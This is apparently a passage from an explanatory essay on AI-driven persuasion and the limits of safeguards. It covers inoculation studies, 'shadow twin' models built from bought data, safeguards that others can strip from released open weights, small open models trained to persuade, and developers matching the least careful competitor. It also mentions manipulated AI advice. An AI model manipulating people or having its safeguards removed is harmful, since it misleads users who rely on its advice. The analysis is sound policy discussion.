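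"Inoculation" teaches people about manipulative techniques before they meet them. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported in 2022 that short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false choices helped people recognise those tricks. In a trial on YouTube, recognition improved by about 5% on average. But Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games in 2023 and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, rather than better at telling true from false.

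None of these studies tested a personal agent that adapts to someone for months. Training people to spot emotional tricks may do little against AI that seems to persuade mainly by making many factual claims, since few people can check dozens of claims during a conversation. Showing two independent explanations of an AI's advice side by side might expose a manipulated one like those Li and Yin created, but this still needs testing.

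### Models outside the safeguards

Even if Diego's clinic met all ten requirements, an insurer could still buy data about him and build a shadow twin. Consent forms, logs and retirement work only if whoever builds the model cooperates, and someone building one secretly has no reason to. Limiting the sale and sharing of personal data would do more, though it wouldn't stop a company from using the data it already has.

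Developers also can't control model weights once they've published them. Meta could stop distributing TRIBE v2, but it couldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Google warns in its framework that releasing a model's weights may let others remove the safeguards trained into it. Developers can also train small open models to persuade well, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, so people can still use AI to persuade effectively when the most advanced commercial models refuse to help.

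Weakly protected models can also lower the standard for other developers. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether other public models have similar abilities and fewer safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

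An operator with an unrestricted model still has to reach people, which was a problem for GoLaxy. Platforms can therefore make covert campaigns harder by removing fake accounts and checking who buys advertisements. These measures do much less to restrain an employer, betting company or companion app that already has access to the people it wants to influence.
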